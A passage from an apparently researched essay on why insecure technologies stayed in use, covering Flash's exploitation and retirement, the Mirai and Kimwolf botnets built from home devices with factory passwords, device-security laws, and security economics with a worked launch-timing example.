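Adobe had long offered automatic updates, but its updater asked the user for permission. Google began to ship Flash inside Chrome in 2010 and updated it along with the browser, and in March 2012 Adobe let its own updater install patches silently on Windows. This helped against exploit kits, which mostly relied on people who had not yet installed a patch, but many companies kept old versions because their internal applications needed them, as Sridhar and colleagues note. Automatic updates also could not stop zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists. The flaw at the top of Recorded Future's 2015 list was in use by December 2014, and Adobe patched it on 2 February 2015.

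A sandbox runs a program with fewer permissions than its user has, so that an attacker who takes over the program still cannot reach the user's files. Google sandboxed Flash in Chrome on Windows in stages, ending with a stronger sandbox in 2012. Adobe added one for Firefox in June of that year. Attackers then needed another flaw, often in Windows itself, to escape the sandbox. Well-funded groups could find both. Threatpost reported that in 2016 Microsoft had singled out APT28, a Russian group that often targets NATO members, for attacks with Flash and Windows zero-days. In NTT Group's ranking, Flash went from one of the top ten flaws to all ten in the years after the sandboxes arrived, which suggests that criminals were not deterred either.

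Click-to-play was the simplest protection. The browser showed a grey box and ran the Flash content only if the user clicked, which would have stopped an invisible advertisement from running. Browsers offered this from the early 2010s, but for Flash, users had to find the option themselves, and Recorded Future was still recommending it as a stop-gap in 2015. Google had a strong reason not to make it the default while 80% of Chrome's desktop users encountered Flash every day, because most users would have had to deal with the box daily.

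### The memory protections of July 2015

In July 2015 Adobe and Project Zero made the list trick much harder. Project Zero's change moved the lists into a separate region of memory, so an overflow elsewhere in the player could no longer corrupt a neighboring list. Adobe's change stored a secret number with each length, and the player shut down if the two did not match. An attacker could still overwrite the length, but did not know the secret number needed to make them match. Brand and Evans explain that both changes were useful because the separate region worked best in 64-bit versions of the player, which have far more room to keep things apart, while the secret number was more important in the 32-bit browsers that many people still ran.

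Attacks declined but did not stop, according to the security company Trend Micro, which The Register (2015) quoted that October in a report on the first new zero-day since the change. Seven exploit kits later included that flaw. Adobe had already needed to strengthen the secret-number check in August, and Evans (2015) then described three possible ways around the original version. Silvanovich (2016), in *The Year In Flash*, listed at least six zero-days between October 2015 and June 2016, and monthly updates that each fixed between 20 and 79 flaws. She also had evidence of progress, as she now found about one bug a week instead of one a day. One exploit from December 2015 had to trigger its bug about 600 times to succeed.

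These protections seem to have achieved more than the earlier ones, but Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player* still counted six Flash flaws among the top ten used by exploit kits in the year to November 2016. Brand and Evans called the work "very far from finished". By then that hardly mattered, because browser makers were already getting rid of Flash.

### Apple's refusal and the Jobs letter

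Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone, which went on sale in 2007. On 29 April 2010 its chief executive, Steve Jobs, published a letter of explanation, which iClarified's *Steve Jobs Posts Thoughts on Flash* (2010) reprinted in full. He gave six reasons:

1. Adobe alone controlled Flash, while the web should run on open standards.
2. iPhone users missed little, because most web video was also available in a format called H.264.
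3. Flash was unreliable, insecure and slow on phones.
4. It drained the battery. An iPhone played H.264 video for up to 10 hours, but video that software had to decode for less than 5.
5. Flash sites were made for a mouse, with menus that opened when the pointer hovered over them.
6. Apple did not want another company's software to stand between its platform and the people who wrote apps for it.

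Jobs called his sixth reason for excluding Flash the most important. He gave security two sentences in a letter of more than 1,500 words. One cited Symantec, which had rated Flash's 2009 security record among the worst, and the other said that Apple did not want to make its devices less reliable and secure. Adobe said Apple wanted to protect its App Store. The letter is a public justification and may not give Apple's real motives, but a company looking for a respectable reason would have had a strong incentive to stress security, and Jobs barely mentioned it.

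His decision meant that website owners had to make a version without Flash if they wanted iPhone users to see a video or a menu. Desktop visitors could use that version too. Adobe stopped developing Flash for phone browsers in November 2011. Flash's replacement was HTML5, a new version of the language used to write web pages. It let browsers play video and, together with JavaScript, draw animations without a plug-in. YouTube made HTML5 its default for video in January 2015.

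### From the Hacking Team leak to the block of 2021

In July 2015 somebody broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments, and published its internal files, which included previously unknown exploits for Flash. eWeek counted three zero-days, while Silvanovich counted two and considered the third flaw unusable. Recorded Future found that exploit kits including Angler added two of them immediately. Mozilla blocked Flash in Firefox until Adobe had a patch, and Facebook's head of security, Alex Stamos, publicly asked Adobe to set a date for the end of Flash.

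Google then restricted Flash in small steps. In September 2015 Chrome began to block Flash advertisements, and in June 2016 Google's own advertising business stopped accepting them, as ITPro's *Google Chrome finally axes Flash* recounts. Fortune (2016) reported that from September 2016 Chrome would block over 90% of the Flash on the web. The last large step was to make HTML5 the default and ask the user before any Flash ran. According to Chromium's *Flash Roadmap*, Google tried this on 1% of users in December 2016 and gave it to everyone in February 2017. At first the prompt appeared only on sites users rarely visited, and over the following months Google extended it to sites they visited more often.

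On 25 July 2017 Adobe announced, together with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020. Krebs on Security (2017) quotes Adobe as saying that open web standards now provided many of the capabilities that plug-ins had introduced. Adobe had built a cut-off date into later versions of the player, which blocked Flash content from 12 January 2021. A Chinese company still maintains a version for mainland China.

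Google published figures for the decline:

| Date | Chrome desktop users who visited a page with Flash on a given day |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About 80% |
| July 2017 | 17% |
| Early 2018 | Under 8% |

The first two figures are in Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*, and The Loop's *Flash usage declines from 80% in 2014 to under 8% today* (2018) reports the third, from a talk by Google's Parisa Tabriz. Daily use halved about every 16 months over the first three years, then halved again in roughly seven months, after Chrome had begun asking users for permission to run Flash and Adobe had announced an end date.

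### Insecurity or a replacement?

The timing is the best evidence that a replacement ended Flash. Criminals were attacking it widely by 2008, and the RSA break-in made world news in 2011, yet in 2014 four in five Chrome users on desktop computers still encountered Flash every day. Use fell only when sites had an alternative. Silverlight, Microsoft's rival plug-in, also fell out of use despite having far fewer reported flaws, and Microsoft ended support for it in October 2021. The comparison is imperfect because Silverlight never had an audience close to the size of Flash's, and by 2015 Google was closing Chrome's old plug-in interface to all plug-in makers, partly for security.

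Flash's insecurity helps explain why browsers blocked it, which the availability of a replacement does not. Old web formats usually stay supported for decades because removing them breaks old pages, and browsers still display pages written in the 1990s. Flash got an end date, and then a block that cut off access to thousands of games and animations. The Chromium Blog's *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (2017) called HTML "faster, safer, and more power efficient", so security was at least one of Google's reasons. The usage figures can't separate the two explanations, because Google was restricting Flash while it measured the fall.

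Most likely, HTML5 and the iPhone made it possible to remove Flash, and its insecurity made browser makers want to do so quickly. Users played little part in the decision. Few people gave up Flash in 2010, when doing so meant losing YouTube on the desktop.

### Four answers for Flash

Experts described the danger of plug-ins early. In February 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, showed on television how a component that Internet Explorer loaded from a web page could queue a bank transfer in the visitor's accounting program. Internet Explorer loaded Flash through the same mechanism. The first prominent reports of memory errors in the Flash player came in 2002 from eEye, the company that had found the flaw that the Code Red worm exploited.

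Flash had a small audience in early 1997, but by June 2003 it was on 97% of desktops. It therefore spread to nearly every computer after the general warning and mostly before the specific ones, and it expanded into video after both. Flash is a middling example of people adopting a technology despite known insecurity, but a very good example of people keeping one while its insecurity was in the news every month.

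Web pages had been infecting visitors through Flash since at least 2008, but the first large harm with a documented cost was the RSA break-in of 2011. Google changed the default in February 2017, 15 years after eEye's reports. Microsoft had taken about half as long to turn on the Windows firewall after Hobbit's warning, but Google's change became easy only once most sites worked without Flash.

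## 2012 to 2026: home devices went online with factory passwords

Browser makers could remove Flash because every copy ran inside a browser they updated. Nobody has that control over the internet-connected cameras, routers and television boxes in people's homes. Thousands of companies make them, many drop a model after a year or two, and owners often cannot change the software. In 2009 researchers warned that criminals would take over these devices, and in 2016 criminals took over enough of them to cut millions of people off from popular websites.

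### Why a camera is easier to take over than a PC

A home camera is a small computer, and the software stored in it is called *firmware*. The company whose name is on a $30 camera may have designed only the case, while another company built the circuit board and a third made the main chip and supplied sample software with it. Each company earns little per camera and nothing after it is sold, so none has much reason to pay engineers to look for flaws.

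Firmware often includes a remote-login service that engineers use for testing. This is usually Telnet, a protocol from the ARPANET years that opens a command line on another machine. If the factory leaves Telnet running, the password is the only protection against anyone who can reach the camera. The cheapest option for a factory is to put the same password on every unit, but then anyone who learns it can log in to any camera of that model. Many makers print these passwords in manuals that anyone can download.

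Changing the password does not always protect a device. After the attacks of 2016, the security company Flashpoint examined video recorders built on boards from Xiongmai, a Chinese supplier. An owner could set a new password on the recorder's web page, but Telnet still accepted the factory one. Xiongmai had written that password into the firmware, and the owner could not change it or turn Telnet off.

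Many devices also have no automatic updates. The owner has to find the model number, look for a file on the maker's website and install it by hand. This works only if someone has written a patch for that brand. *A Large-Scale Analysis of the Security of Embedded Firmwares* (Costin, Zaddach and colleagues, 2014) examined some 32,000 firmware files and found the same flaws in products from different brands. Outsiders rarely know which brands buy from the same supplier, so a device can stay vulnerable even after another brand has fixed the same flaw.

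### Warnings before 2016

In 2009 a team at Columbia University scanned about 130 million internet addresses for devices that still had their factory passwords. The team found factory passwords on 45% of the 2,729 Linksys routers it could reach in the United States, according to Benton's *Scan of Internet Uncovers Thousands of Vulnerable Embedded Devices*. Salvatore Stolfo, the professor in charge, predicted that the devices would be "owned and used by bot herders and other miscreants". Softpedia's *Six Million Vulnerable Embedded Network Devices Connected to the Internet* quotes the team's conclusion that someone could build a large botnet from such devices alone.

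*A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices* (Cui and Stolfo, 2010) describes a scan that the researchers extended to 3.2 billion addresses, most of the internet. Their program looked for machines answering on the Telnet or web port, recognised the model from the text it sent back, and tried only the published factory login for that model. Of the 3.9 million devices it recognised, 540,435 (13.8%) gave it full control. The researchers tracked about 102,000 of the open devices, and four months later over 96% of those they could still reach still accepted the factory login.

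They also found a safer design in one Polycom video conferencing unit, which used its own serial number as its first password, so the scanner had no common password to try. A serial number is a weak password, but giving each unit a different one was clearly practical in 2010.

An anonymous researcher went further in 2012 and broke the law by putting a program on other people's devices. The program tried four logins, such as "root" with the password "root", and installed itself wherever one worked, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher ropes poorly protected devices into botnet to map the Internet*. About 420,000 devices took part in a scan of every address on the internet between March and December 2012, according to a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list (2013). SecurityWeek's *Security Researcher Built Sketchy 420k Node Botnet to Conduct "Internet Census"* reports that the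 researcher found about 1.2 million unprotected devices, including webcams, routers and printers.

In 2012 hackers used a flaw that let them skip the login on cameras made by TRENDnet, and posted links to live video from nearly 700 of them, some of it showing babies asleep. The US Federal Trade Commission settled its case against the company in 2013, the agency's first over an ordinary connected product. None of this visibly slowed sales. Gartner estimated that the world had 0.9 billion connected devices in 2009, leaving out PCs, tablets and phones, and 8.4 billion in 2017. Both figures include industrial equipment.

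### Mirai

On 1 August 2016 a program called Mirai began to spread among home devices. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked it for seven months by watching 4.7 million unused addresses, a method CAIDA had used on Code Red. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because a number that is normally random always matched the address being probed.

The program spread in five steps:

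1. An infected device tries random addresses until one of them answers on a Telnet port.
2. It attempts to log in with ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a list of 62.
3. If a pair works, it reports the address and the login to a server run by the attackers.
4. Another server logs in and installs Mirai.
5. The new device starts scanning too, and waits for orders to attack.

The list contained factory logins for cameras, video recorders, routers and printers, including a printer whose password was eight zeros. If a device's login was on the list and every pair was equally likely to be tried, each visit had a 10 in 62 chance (16%) of succeeding. After ten visits, the chance of at least one success was 83%.

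| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| After 1 minute | 834 |
| After 10 minutes | about 11,000 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

Mirai doubled about every 75 minutes at first, far more slowly than the Windows worms, but within a day it had infected more machines than most network operators could have handled. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together accounted for 41.5% of the infections. Researchers could identify fewer than a third of the devices, because Mirai shut down many of the services that would have revealed the model. Most of those they identified were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, and the most common makers included Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco.

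Mirai was stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it, but this helped little if the password stayed the same. The unused addresses received 116.2 billion probes in about 212 days, or one per address every 12 minutes. At a 16% chance of success per probe, a restarted camera would on average have had a little over an hour before Mirai infected it again. This estimate is only approximate because some of the probes targeted services other than Telnet.

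### Krebs, Dyn and Deutsche Telekom

Mirai's operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines together send a target more traffic than it can handle. On 21 September 2016 they attacked the website of cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, about twice the size of the largest previous attack on a named target. On 30 September somebody published Mirai's source code, and rival groups began running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate sets of control servers.

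Dyn, an American company, ran Domain Name System servers that browsers used to find its customers' websites. On 21 October one of the new Mirai groups flooded those servers with requests, and for much of the day many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Amazon, although the sites themselves were working. The requests came from about 107,000 addresses, 71% of which matched devices that researchers had seen running Mirai's scans. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attackers were after gaming sites and cut off the rest by accident, because they also attacked PlayStation and Xbox services that day and the Dyn servers they chose handled PlayStation's domain names.

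Xiongmai's boards were in many of the infected cameras and recorders. The company recalled some products from the American market and said that owners should have changed their passwords, but Flashpoint had found that many owners could not change them.

The damage was easier to repair in Germany. In late November a version of Mirai that attacked a flaw in the remote management of routers knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The company soon updated the routers remotely. Europe had briefly held a large share of the infections, but most were gone within two weeks. Cameras whose makers had no connection to them could not be fixed this way. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that nothing publicly visible identifies the owner of such a device, so even a network operator who spots it may have no one to contact.

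In December 2017 three young Americans pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. Two of them had run a company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks.

### After Mirai, in more than half of homes

*All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) examined home networks from the inside, whereas Cui and Stolfo had seen only devices that could be reached from the internet. It used scans of 83 million devices in 16 million households that had run a security tool from the antivirus company Avast. On several continents, more than half of the households had at least one connected device besides their computers and phones. People who run antivirus scans are not typical, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the survey shows that many households still used connected devices after Mirai.

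Guessable passwords were still a problem three years after the Dyn attack, though how common they were varied by region. Fewer than 17% of TP-Link home routers in North America had them, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. About 14,000 companies made the devices in the survey, but 100 of them made 90%. A government could therefore improve security in most homes by dealing with a few large makers, but it would miss the many small brands whose devices made up many of the machines criminals hijacked in 2025.

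IoT Analytics, a market research firm, estimated the number of connected devices at about 21 billion in 2025. Gartner's earlier estimates used different definitions, so the growth since 2017 is only roughly known.

### Malware in the box, and botnets behind the router

Changing the password does not help if a device comes with malware. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN described BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of more than a million cheap Android devices such as television boxes, tablets and projectors. The FBI warned in June that criminals had installed malware on some of the devices before sale and had infected others through apps that buyers had to download during set-up. In July Google sued the unnamed operators and said the botnet included more than ten million devices. The operators used the devices for advertising fraud and rented out the buyers' internet connections.

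Attackers could also reach home devices through *residential proxy* services, which let customers send traffic through somebody's home so that websites see an ordinary household. Some owners install the proxy software knowingly, and others get it with a cheap television box. If the service was badly designed, a customer could also send traffic to other devices in the same home. The router would normally have blocked a stranger's requests, but these came from inside the home network. Many television boxes accepted commands from the local network without a password.

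The operators of the Kimwolf botnet spread it in this way from October 2025. They used Aisuru, an older botnet descended from Mirai, to start it, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). The security firm Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets had copied the method by March. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) counts more than two million Android devices in Kimwolf, mostly off-brand televisions and set-top boxes. US prosecutors later put the number at more than one million.

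In November 2025 Aisuru and Kimwolf carried out the largest attack recorded until then, 31.4 terabits per second for 35 seconds. It was about 50 times as large as the attack on Krebs and nearly six times as large as the biggest of 2024. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted 47.1 million DDoS attacks in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, but Krebs and the US Justice Department also describe record volumes.

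On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany announced that they had seized servers and domain names belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two similar botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. He faces up to ten years in prison if convicted. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) reports that prosecutors also unsealed warrants against services behind 45 DDoS-for-hire sites, and that some of Kimwolf's victims had lost over a million dollars.

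Seizing a botnet's servers ends its operators' control but does not change the devices. In July 2026 Arelion, a global backbone network operator, still named Aisuru as the most disruptive botnet in its data, responsible for about a third of DDoS traffic (Tarre, 2026, *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*). Those figures may include months before the March operation, so they cannot show how far Aisuru recovered.

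### What an owner would have noticed

Estimates put Aisuru and Kimwolf together at one to four million devices. If all of them joined the November attack, each sent between 8 and 31 megabits per second:

31.4 trillion bits per second ÷ 4 million devices ≈ 8 million bits per second

31.4 trillion bits per second ÷ 1 million devices ≈ 31 million bits per second

Many home connections can carry that much traffic, and the attack lasted 35 seconds. A video call might have stuttered, but the television box would have kept showing films, and its owner had no screen where a warning could appear. Most of the loss fell on the target and the network companies in between, so it was an external cost, much like that of the spam sent by infected PCs in 2008.

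BADBOX and the proxy services harmed owners more. When a stranger commits fraud through a household's connection, the victim's records show that household's IP address. An owner contacted by a bank or the police would have little reason to suspect the television.

### What the laws require

| Rule | Date | What makers must do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB-327 | 1 January 2020 | Include "reasonable" security. For a device that accepts logins from outside the home, either a different password on each unit or a forced change at first use is enough | State and local government lawyers. Buyers cannot sue under it |
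| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | Stop using shared default passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long security updates will continue | Fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
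| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Ship products with secure defaults, and fix flaws for at least five years or for the product's expected life if that is shorter | The same maximum fines |

The California law responded to the weakness that Mirai exploited, and its clearest clause deals with passwords. It has led to no prominent case. The law probably changed products sold elsewhere too, because California is a large market and makers have little reason to produce a less safe version for other states. But its effect is hard to separate from the shift to individual passwords that some makers had already begun.

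The British government published a voluntary code in 2018 and turned three of its points into law after too few manufacturers followed it. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a company may promise two years of them, or none, as long as it tells the buyer. The rules also bind importers and shops, so they can cover products from brands with no office in Britain. Here too, there have been no large public fines so far.

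Under the European reporting rules, a maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The rules, which national authorities enforce, took effect less than a month ago, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. The law's main duties begin in December 2027. They make security a condition for selling in the EU, and small companies are not exempt, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Since August 2025, a narrower EU rule has required basic protections in wireless devices that connect to the internet.

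In March 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission approved the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary shield logo that makers can put on connected devices that meet a security standard. Buyers scan an accompanying code for details such as how long updates will last. The White House launched the label in January 2025. The commission then investigated UL Solutions, the company it had picked to run the scheme, over its ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before any labelled product had gone on sale. Under a presidential order of June 2025, such devices sold to the federal government are to carry the label from January 2027. Researchers have tested in experiments whether buyers would pay more for a label like this.

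The rise in attacks since 2020 is weak evidence against these laws, because they govern new sales and devices bought earlier stay online for years. Attackers have also moved to methods that password rules don't prevent. In April 2025, according to the Chinese research group XLab, Aisuru's operators broke into the router maker Totolink's update server and used it to infect routers that contacted it.

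### Four answers for home devices

Stolfo's team publicly described the weakness in 2009 and measured it in 2010. About 0.9 billion devices of all kinds were connected worldwide at the time, a small share of them in homes. The total grew about ninefold over the next eight years, so these devices spread after the team had warned of the exact weakness and the kind of criminal who would use it. This makes home devices as clear a case of known insecurity as email.

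The attacks on Krebs and Dyn in September and October 2016 were the first large harm. Some makers had changed their defaults before anyone required it, but the first general change came with California's law, which took effect in 2020, 11 years after the warning. Britain followed 15 years after the warning, and the European duties will apply 18 years after it.

Microsoft's firewall update could change computers people already owned, but the password laws cannot change devices people already own. The European reporting duty does cover products already on the market, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), but it only requires makers to report flaws. The duty to fix them generally covers only products sold from December 2027.

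## Why sellers and buyers did not wait for security

In all four histories, people kept selling and using a product for years after someone had publicly described its weakness. Around 2000, a few economists and computer scientists began to explain such delays by asking who gains and who loses from insecurity. Anderson writes in *Security Economics* that people sometimes credit the field to his December 2001 talk, but that the story is more complex. The field's explanations overlap, and each fits some of the four histories better than others.

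### Losses that fall on strangers

In June 2000 the economist Hal Varian wrote a newspaper column about attacks that had flooded large websites with traffic from other people's computers. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), reports his argument that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machines, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Varian wanted the cost to fall on the networks that the traffic came from, since they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. Also in 2000, according to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared insecure PCs to air pollution, because people who connect them, like people who burn coal, do not bear all the harm they cause. They proposed a trade in vulnerability credits, modelled on carbon credits.

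Externalities explain well why people bought cameras that were hijacked and PCs that sent spam, since the owners lost little. They explain much less about Melissa and Blaster, which struck the buyers' own mail systems and computers, or about exploit kits, which attacked people browsing with Flash. These victims had good reason to care about security but kept using the products.

Anderson's evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. A comparison of a few countries cannot rule out other causes. Deutsche Telekom, however, had a motive similar to the American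 banks' when it quickly repaired its customers' routers after Mirai, because the outage had hurt its own business.

### Why being first mattered more than being safe

A product has *network effects* if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Anderson adds two other features of software. The first copy costs a great deal to make and later copies almost nothing, and customers who have built their work around one product find it expensive to switch. These three features together tend to leave one dominant firm, so a maker that arrives late with a safer product may find no market left. Anderson therefore thinks the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is often perfectly rational.

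Anderson adds that a company building a platform such as Windows has to win over the people who write programs for it. Customers buy the system with the most programs, and a larger customer base attracts more programmers. Strict security makes a programmer's job harder, so it makes the platform less attractive when its maker most needs to attract programmers. He uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had so little security. Windows NT did have access controls, but most programs ran with an administrator's powers, which made the controls largely irrelevant.

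The later history of Windows also fits this pattern. By 2004, when Service Pack 2 turned on the firewall and broke some administrators' tools, Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, and few programmers could afford to abandon it. But a dominant firm whose customers cannot easily leave also has little reason to improve, and Microsoft acted only after the Blaster worm.

Network effects helped Flash spread, because websites chose the plug-in that nearly all their visitors already had. No seller was hoping to dominate email, but network effects still worked against secure alternatives such as Privacy Enhanced Mail.

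This explanation does not fit home cameras. A camera is no more useful when the neighbours have one too, and hardly anyone writes programs for it. Its maker hurries because the model will be on sale for only a year or two and must compete on price. The cameras' weakness, a factory password printed in a public manual, was also the easiest to avoid of all these cases.

### Security that buyers cannot see

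Anderson also borrowed the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of getting a good car will offer $2,000. At that price no owner of a good car will sell, so only bad cars remain. Once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

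Two cameras may look alike even though one costs $3 more to make because each unit has its own password and the maker will supply updates for five years. A buyer in a shop cannot check either feature. If the safer camera sells for more, it loses sales to the cheaper one, and if it sells for the same price, its maker earns $3 less on each. Either way, the maker has a reason to leave out both features.

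Akerlof assumes that the seller knows the product's quality. But a company that puts its name on somebody else's circuit board may know as little about the firmware as the buyer does, and nobody at Microsoft or Adobe knew in advance which flaws attackers would find. Buyers' ignorance cannot be the whole explanation either. In a 1998 bulletin, Microsoft told people who needed more protection to use Windows NT, yet companies with many technical staff kept buying Windows 98. Flash and most email programs were free, so a buyer could not pay less for a bad one.

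A trusted security label should help if buyers lack information. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, asked people to choose between devices that differed in price, functions and security label. Participants were more likely to pick a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They were generally willing to pay most for premium functions, but with two of the label designs they would pay as much for security. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) found that their 1,371 participants mostly recognised which practices were risky, but their willingness to buy did not always match, sometimes because the safer device seemed less convenient.

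The participants were not spending their own money, and the experiments drew their attention to security more than a shop might. The studies suggest that some demand for safety exists when people can see how secure a product is, but they cannot show how much of that demand would remain in a shop if safer cameras cost more. The American Cyber Trust Mark might have provided that evidence if it had reached the shops.

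A label's value also depends on who awards it. Anderson describes how European governments, and later the international Common Criteria scheme, let vendors pay for the evaluation of their own products, so vendors could look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions or charged the least. Under the older American scheme, the government evaluated the products it would itself rely on.

### "Sell First, Fix Later"

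Anderson explained why a maker hurries, and *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models how much it should hurry. In the model, a software maker chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Waiting gives the maker time to remove bugs but delays sales. The maker pays once to write a patch, and sending it to another customer costs almost nothing.

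That last assumption ties quality to the size of the market. Suppose a patch costs $2 million to write. That is $20 per customer for a program with 100,000 customers, and 20 cents for one with 10 million. A carmaker pays for each car it recalls, so selling more cars does not make each repair cheaper. In the model, a software maker with a larger market has an incentive to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch later. A maker that invests more in its ability to patch can also release earlier.

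In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods at comparable costs, and invests more in supporting it afterwards. Yet both versions of the paper find that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because the monopolist cannot charge for everything customers gain from each extra month of use, so it undervalues speed. When Arora and colleagues added a competitor, the firm whose product was worth more to customers always entered the market earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but better support.

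Later work also considered how users affect release dates. In *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013), customers find bugs for the maker, which makes early release cheaper. Mozilla, for example, was receiving 2.5 million automatic crash reports a day from its users. But the maker also loses goodwill in proportion to both the number of bugs and the number of users, and a poor first version slows adoption. August and Niculescu find cases in which a maker should release later when its customers report more errors.

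*Sell First, Fix Later* describes Microsoft and Adobe fairly well, since both could write one patch for hundreds of millions of machines, but many camera makers sold first and never fixed anything. The paper concludes that a monopolist releases software too late, but it considers only the maker and its customers. Counting other people's losses would make the best release date later. Customers also have to install the patches. August, Dao and Kim point out that some Windows patches have crashed the computers they were meant to protect, which gives people a reason to delay installing them. Many owners were slow to patch even after Code Red.

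### A worked example of launching now or a year later

A hypothetical company has a program that will be out of date in four years. If it launches now, it sells a million copies a year and earns $20 on each. If it spends a year on security first, it has three years left and sells only 700,000 copies a year, because a rival has taken some of its customers. Testing and patches together cost $5 million either way. A major attack would do $200 million of damage, but the company would bear only $20 million of that, in lost customers and support calls. The extra year cuts the chance of such an attack from 30% to 10%.

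| | Launch now | Launch a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sold | 4 million | 2.1 million |
| Earnings from sales | $80 million | $42 million |
| Testing and patches | $5 million | $5 million |
| Company's expected loss from an attack | 30% × $20 million = $6 million | 10% × $20 million = $2 million |
| Profit | $69 million | $35 million |

By launching now the company earns $34 million more. Waiting saves it $4 million in expected losses but costs it $38 million in sales. If *M* is the company's own loss from an attack, waiting pays only when

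(0.30 − 0.10) × M > $38 million

so *M* has to exceed $190 million. The company would have to bear 95% of the damage, instead of 10%, before it had a reason to wait. Other changes move that threshold:

| Change to the example | Own loss above which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| None | $190 million |
| No rival, so the company still sells a million copies a year after the delay | $100 million |
| The year's work cuts the chance of an attack only from 30% to 29% | $3.8 billion, 19 times the total damage |
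| The delay loses no sales at all | Any amount |

Launching early can also be the better choice for everyone taken together. In the original example, waiting would prevent $40 million of expected damage, but it would cost the company $38 million and leave 1.9 million people without the program. If each of them would have got $10 more value from it than they paid, they lose another $19 million. Waiting then costs $57 million in total, more than the damage it prevents, unless those people can turn to the rival's product and it is safer.

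But suppose an attack would do $1 billion of damage, and the company still bears a tenth of it. Waiting would then be better for the public, because it would prevent $200 million of expected damage at a cost of at most $57 million. The company, however, would still earn $18 million more by launching at once.

### What a year of extra work would have bought

The example assumes that a year of work makes a large difference, but that depends on the kind of weakness. Anderson imagines a system the size of Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions imply a tenth of each.)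 Even after ten years of such testing, the defender would still miss the attacker's bug about 90% of the time.

Better development methods reduce defects more than extra months of work do. August and Niculescu cite averages of 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code at the least organised software companies and 1.05 at the most disciplined. At those rates, a program of 40 million lines, the size they give for Windows XP Professional, would contain about 300,000 defects or 42,000. Most would not affect security, but an attacker needs only one that does. Anderson notes that a single change, such as a new compiler, can sometimes remove a whole class of bugs, and Microsoft attempted something like that when it recompiled parts of Windows for Service Pack 2.

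Much of the known insecurity in the four histories could have been fixed without a year of testing. Turning on the Windows XP firewall would have broken some games and file sharing, and giving each camera its own password would have added a little to its cost. The makers avoided these drawbacks because few buyers would have noticed the improved security. By contrast, Flash's makers could not have found most of its memory errors even by delaying it for a year.

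### Why attackers left so many weak systems alone

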